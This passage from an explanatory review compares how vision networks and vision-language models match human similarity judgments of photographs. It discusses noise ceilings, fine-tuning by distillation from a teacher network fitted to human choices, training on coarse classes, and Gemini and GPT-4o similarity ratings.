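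Making the classifiers larger did not help either. Of the three ViT classifiers, the smallest had the best raw match within single domains and the largest had the worst. Training on Ecoset instead of ImageNet lowered the fine-grained scores of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 by about 5 points, hardly changed AlexNet's, and raised Inception v3's by 14.

The choice of layer may also make some recent networks look worse than they are. Muttenthaler and colleagues took features from the end of SigLIP's image encoder and from the second-to-last layer of the other networks. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that, for judgments of geometric shapes, convolutional networks matched people best in their final layer, while vision transformers trained on images with text, as SigLIP was, did so in their middle layers. If the same holds for photographs, SigLIP's raw scores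 underestimate how well it can match people.

### How close the best network is to the limit

DINOv1's 62.9% and the human figure of 65.9%, which Muttenthaler and colleagues treat as a noise ceiling, measure different kinds of agreement. The human figure is the rate at which one person agrees with the majority of the other four, while the network's is the rate at which it agrees with the majority of all five. These rates can be very different, because a majority is usually easier to predict than one person.

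Suppose that on every triplet, 73% of people would pick the same photograph and the rest would split evenly between the other two. One person would then agree with the majority of four others about 66% of the time. A model that always picked the most popular photograph would match the majority of five people about 91% of the time, if ties are broken at random. If everyone instead agreed on half of the triplets and guessed on the rest, both figures would be about 67%.

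The true limit probably lies between these two cases, so DINOv1 may have room to improve by far more than three points. On coarse-grained triplets, the human figure is not a limit, because some retrained networks exceeded it by almost 7 points.

### Whether networks capture local similarity

Muttenthaler and colleagues write that networks "successfully encode the local human-perceived similarity structure" of closely related things, such as dog breeds. This claim seems to contradict the weak fine-grained scores they report for most networks.

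Both can be true if "local" refers to which pictures are close together, not their exact order. Suppose a network places every photograph of a golf cart in one small region of its feature space, far from photographs of anything else. It will do well on class-boundary triplets, because it only has to reject the picture that isn't a golf cart. But if the positions within that region are arbitrary, it will do no better than chance on triplets of three golf carts. ViT-L's scores of 93.7% and 40.8% come close to this pattern.

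The statement may also mean that networks capture similarity within a domain better than broad similarity. Seven recent networks had an average raw rank correlation with human judgments of 0.35 within single domains and 0.28 on Peterson and colleagues' mixed set. But 0.35 is still weak, and the people in Levels never compared breeds of dog. Neither result supports a strong claim that networks match human judgments of closely related things.

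### Fine-tuning on artificial judgments

An obvious way to reduce the misfit is to continue training a network on human choices, which is called fine-tuning. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tried this with the odd-one-out choices for 1,854 pictures, the networks overfitted and, in almost all cases, became worse at learning to name ImageNet photographs from one example per label. The researchers therefore used the human choices to build a teacher network and trained other networks on its answers.

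The teacher was a large version of SigLIP. They fitted a full linear transformation to its features, using the penalty that keeps the map close to uniform scaling. Their targets were estimates of how likely people were to make each choice, which preserved near-ties between options. The teacher's accuracy on the human choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a ceiling of 66.7%.

Next they used the teacher's features to sort ImageNet's photographs into 500 clusters. From these they built 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For every triplet, they converted the teacher's three pairwise similarities into the probability that each pair was the most similar. These probabilities served as simulated human judgments.

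Finally, they adjusted all the weights of another network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, a process called distillation. For one triplet, the quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} p \log \frac{p}{q} + \lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

where $p$ is the teacher's probability for a pair and $q$ is the student's. The first term is zero when the two agree. If the teacher gives the three pairs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is about 0.20. The second term penalises moving the student's internal weights $\theta$ far from their original values $\theta_0$.

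On fine-grained triplets, the student networks scored between 58.9% and 62.9% after fine-tuning. ViT-L improved most, by almost half of its original score, while DINOv1 stayed at 62.9%. Scores rose to between 65.7% and 68.6% on coarse-grained triplets, and to 93% or 94% on class boundaries.

The fine-grained gain surprised Muttenthaler and colleagues because the human choices were so broad. Every student did better than the teacher on fine-grained triplets, so the students can't simply have copied its answers. The researchers suggest that combining human judgments about broad categories with the teacher's local structure made the features more human-like at every level.

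Fine-tuning also made the networks' uncertainty more human-like. A network is uncertain about a triplet when it assigns nearly equal similarities to the three pairs, and people tend to take longer on triplets they disagree about. Before fine-tuning, the rank correlation between network uncertainty and people's response times on fine-grained triplets was at most 0.16, and it was higher for every network afterward.

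Unlike reweighting or a linear map, fine-tuning changes what the features respond to. It can teach a network a distinction that no linear map could have extracted from the original features, so its success doesn't show that those features already contained the missing distinctions.

### How much the human judgments contributed

To measure how much of the improvement came from human choices, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the original SigLIP teacher, without fitting it to any similarity judgments. The table shows the average rank correlation with people's ratings across Peterson and colleagues' five single domains.

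| Network | Raw | Fine-tuned, teacher not fitted to people | Fine-tuned, teacher fitted to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.330 | 0.461 | 0.459 |
| ViT-B | 0.234 | 0.421 | 0.449 |
| ViT-L | 0.221 | 0.421 | 0.447 |
| DINOv1 | 0.474 | 0.431 | 0.475 |
| DINOv2 | 0.462 | 0.494 | 0.524 |
| CapPa | 0.383 | 0.419 | 0.481 |
| SigLIP | 0.329 | 0.419 | 0.484 |
| Average | 0.348 | 0.438 | 0.474 |

Within single domains, the unfitted teacher produced about 70% of the gain on average, and more than half in five of the seven networks. On the mixed set, the average rose from 0.28 to 0.43 with the unfitted teacher and to 0.70 with the fitted one, so the unfitted teacher produced only about a third of the gain. The human choices mattered most for broad comparisons, as expected, since they were choices between different kinds of object.

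The control shows that much of the within-domain misfit can be reduced without any similarity judgments, although it still involves human influence because SigLIP learned from captions that people wrote. The three ViT classifiers gained the most, which again suggests that training with labels caused much of their misfit.

As with the linear maps, scores improved significantly for animals and vehicles, but Muttenthaler and colleagues saw no apparent difference for fruits, vegetables or furniture, the domain where VGG's raw score had been lowest. If those three domains didn't change at all, animals and vehicles must have risen by about 0.3 each for the five-domain average to rise by 0.126.

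A large misfit therefore remains. The best fine-tuned network reached a rank correlation of 0.52 within single domains, while all seven reached between 0.66 and 0.71 on the mixed set. VGG's raw R² values for the same five domains correspond to ordinary correlations that average 0.59. VGG isn't necessarily better, because ordinary and rank correlations can differ a great deal when a few pairs have very high ratings, and Peterson and colleagues also normalised the features. But there is no sign in these scores that newer networks have closed the gap.

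A further experiment suggests that the human choices did affect comparisons within a single label. Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of ViT-B, the first with the teacher fitted to human choices and the second with the other teacher. They then asked 49 people to rate the similarity of 200 pairs of photographs that shared a label and on which the two copies disagreed most. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the first copy's similarity scores and −0.12 with the second's. Every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that had higher similarity in the first copy.

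This seems to conflict with the small difference between the two versions of ViT-B on Peterson and colleagues' ratings (0.45 and 0.42). One reason may be that the new test used only pairs on which the copies disagreed strongly, which are unlikely to be typical. Another is that participants were told to ignore superficial visual features. The copy without human data seemed to separate photographs by features such as colour or style, which people may well use without that instruction.

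Fine-tuning also seems to harm classification less than reweighting did. When Tarigopula and colleagues applied ridge weights to VGG, it classified almost no objects correctly. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained new classifiers on their student networks' features with one example per label, including species of bird and flower, and accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests. The comparison is loose because VGG had to use its original final layer, while the student networks got new classifiers.

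### Training on eight broad classes

If detailed labels cause some of the misfit, training with broader labels might avoid it. *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) tested this by training hundreds of networks from scratch on 2 to 64 classes.

They derived the classes from networks that others had already trained. For example, they computed CLIP's features for about 1.26 million ImageNet photographs and found the principal components of those features. Splitting the photographs at the median of the first component gives two classes, also splitting on the second gives four, and adding the third gives eight. In CLIP, the first component separates natural from manufactured things, and the second separates large cats from fruit on branches.

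Mehta and Bonner compared the networks' raw similarities with other researchers' model of human similarity, which was fitted to 4.7 million odd-one-out choices among 1,854 kinds of object. An AlexNet-style network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes matched people better than the same design trained on 1,000 labels, and better than every ready-made network they tried, including CLIP and DINOv3. Training on coarse classes with about 1% of the photographs still gave a better match than training on 1,000 labels with all of them.

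Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes by hand, based on whether something is natural or artificial, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. These worked better than the 1,000 labels, though slightly less well than the CLIP-derived classes.

For broad distinctions, the results fit the view that networks represent human categories but weight them wrongly. Some of the coarse classes came from AlexNet's own features, so AlexNet already contained them. Four of these classes overlapped in a plot of the two main components of AlexNet's features. A new network trained to classify only those four separated them, and networks trained on AlexNet-derived classes matched human judgments better than one trained on 1,000 labels.

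The change involves more than dropping minor features, however. When Mehta and Bonner kept only the leading components of the 1,000-label network, it still matched human similarity judgments less well than a network trained on coarse labels. They didn't fit a weighted map to those judgments, which might have closed more of the gap.

They also report that the eight-class network did better in all ten of the broad categories they examined, such as living things, and for 82% of individual objects. These scores don't test fit within a domain, because each object's score comes from comparing it with all 1,853 others. For a gorilla, only 204 of those comparisons, or 11%, are with other living things, and the rest are with things such as engines and asparagus.

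A network could therefore give every animal the same features and still get a good score for gorillas, as long as it placed animals correctly relative to everything else. Comparing each living thing only with the other 204 living things would be a fairer test and would need no new data.

The result of such a test is hard to predict. A network trained on eight classes isn't directly rewarded for telling two kinds of bird apart, so it might lose differences that people notice. But training also pushes it less than an ordinary classifier to separate lions from tigers, which might leave related animals closer together. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that fine-grained recognition must require learning more than a few broad distinctions, and suggest training on coarse classes first and finer ones later.

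### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input, so researchers can ask them for similarity judgments directly. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave two of Google's models the Levels triplets and asked which image in each triplet was least similar to the other two.

| Triplets | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Three different kinds of thing | 61.3% | 55.0% |
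| Three photographs with one label | 61.3% | 58.8% |
| Two of one kind, one of another | 89.9% | 89.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to human agreement on coarse-grained triplets (61.3% against 61.9%) and was within 5 points of it on fine-grained ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that both models still do substantially worse than their fine-tuned networks. That is true for coarse-grained triplets, but 2.5 Pro's fine-grained score is within the fine-tuned networks' range. Google has since released newer models, which may do better.

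A vision-language model can process the pictures and the question together before it answers, while a raw similarity score applies one fixed formula to features computed for each picture separately. A good answer therefore shows that the model can make a human-like judgment when asked, but not that similarities computed from its features would match people's.

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, ran a more detailed test within one domain, using 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological categories. GPT-4o and versions of Llama 4, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL rated the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9, as people had done in earlier work. For image networks, including ResNet-50, the researchers computed distances between features.

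When Sanders and colleagues averaged the ratings for each pair of rock categories, most models matched people closely, and the vision-language models matched them best. For individual pairs of rocks, the match was only modest. The researchers think this is mainly due to noise, because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. Averaging the 144 pairs in each category comparison avoids that problem but hides any differences between individual rocks. With so few ratings per pair, the data can't show how well the models match people on single photographs.

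Sanders and colleagues, including Robert Nosofsky, drew on the idea behind his attention model to test whether the models they compared with people might share people's dimensions but weight them differently. For each model, they used multidimensional scaling to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space. They then rotated, shifted and stretched that space to match human ratings of properties such as lightness and grain size, along with an eighth dimension, derived from human similarity ratings, that seems to reflect shape.

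After this adjustment, GPT-4o's positions correlated with the human ones at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size. All the kinds of model tested, including ResNet-50, recovered these three dimensions well. Because the stretching was part of the fit, these correlations show which dimensions the models share with people, but not whether the models give those dimensions the same emphasis as people do. The fit adjusts only eight dimensions for 360 rocks, so it is much less flexible than most of the maps fitted to network features.

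A shared dimension can seem to be missing when a model's space has too few dimensions, as happened with colour. On the dimension from red to green, the correlation was 0.01 for ResNet-50 and 0.32 for GPT-4o. When Sanders and colleagues gave GPT-4o's space ten dimensions instead of eight, its correlation rose to 0.80, so its ratings evidently contained information about colour that eight dimensions couldn't represent. The same may be true of ResNet-50, so its correlation of 0.01 doesn't prove that its features lack this information.

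Sanders and colleagues then used the eight-dimensional spaces in a simple version of Nosofsky's model, with no attention weights, to predict how people had sorted 120 igneous rocks into ten categories. The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's answers better than the space from human similarity ratings did. This is probably because the human ratings were sparse and noisy, while each model rated every pair, so the result does not show that the models are more human-like than people. Still, distances from these two models predicted human behaviour within a single domain without separate weights for each dimension.

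For faces, the closest recent evidence is less encouraging, but Guo and colleagues tested only networks with the older VGG-16 design, so we can infer little about current models from their results.
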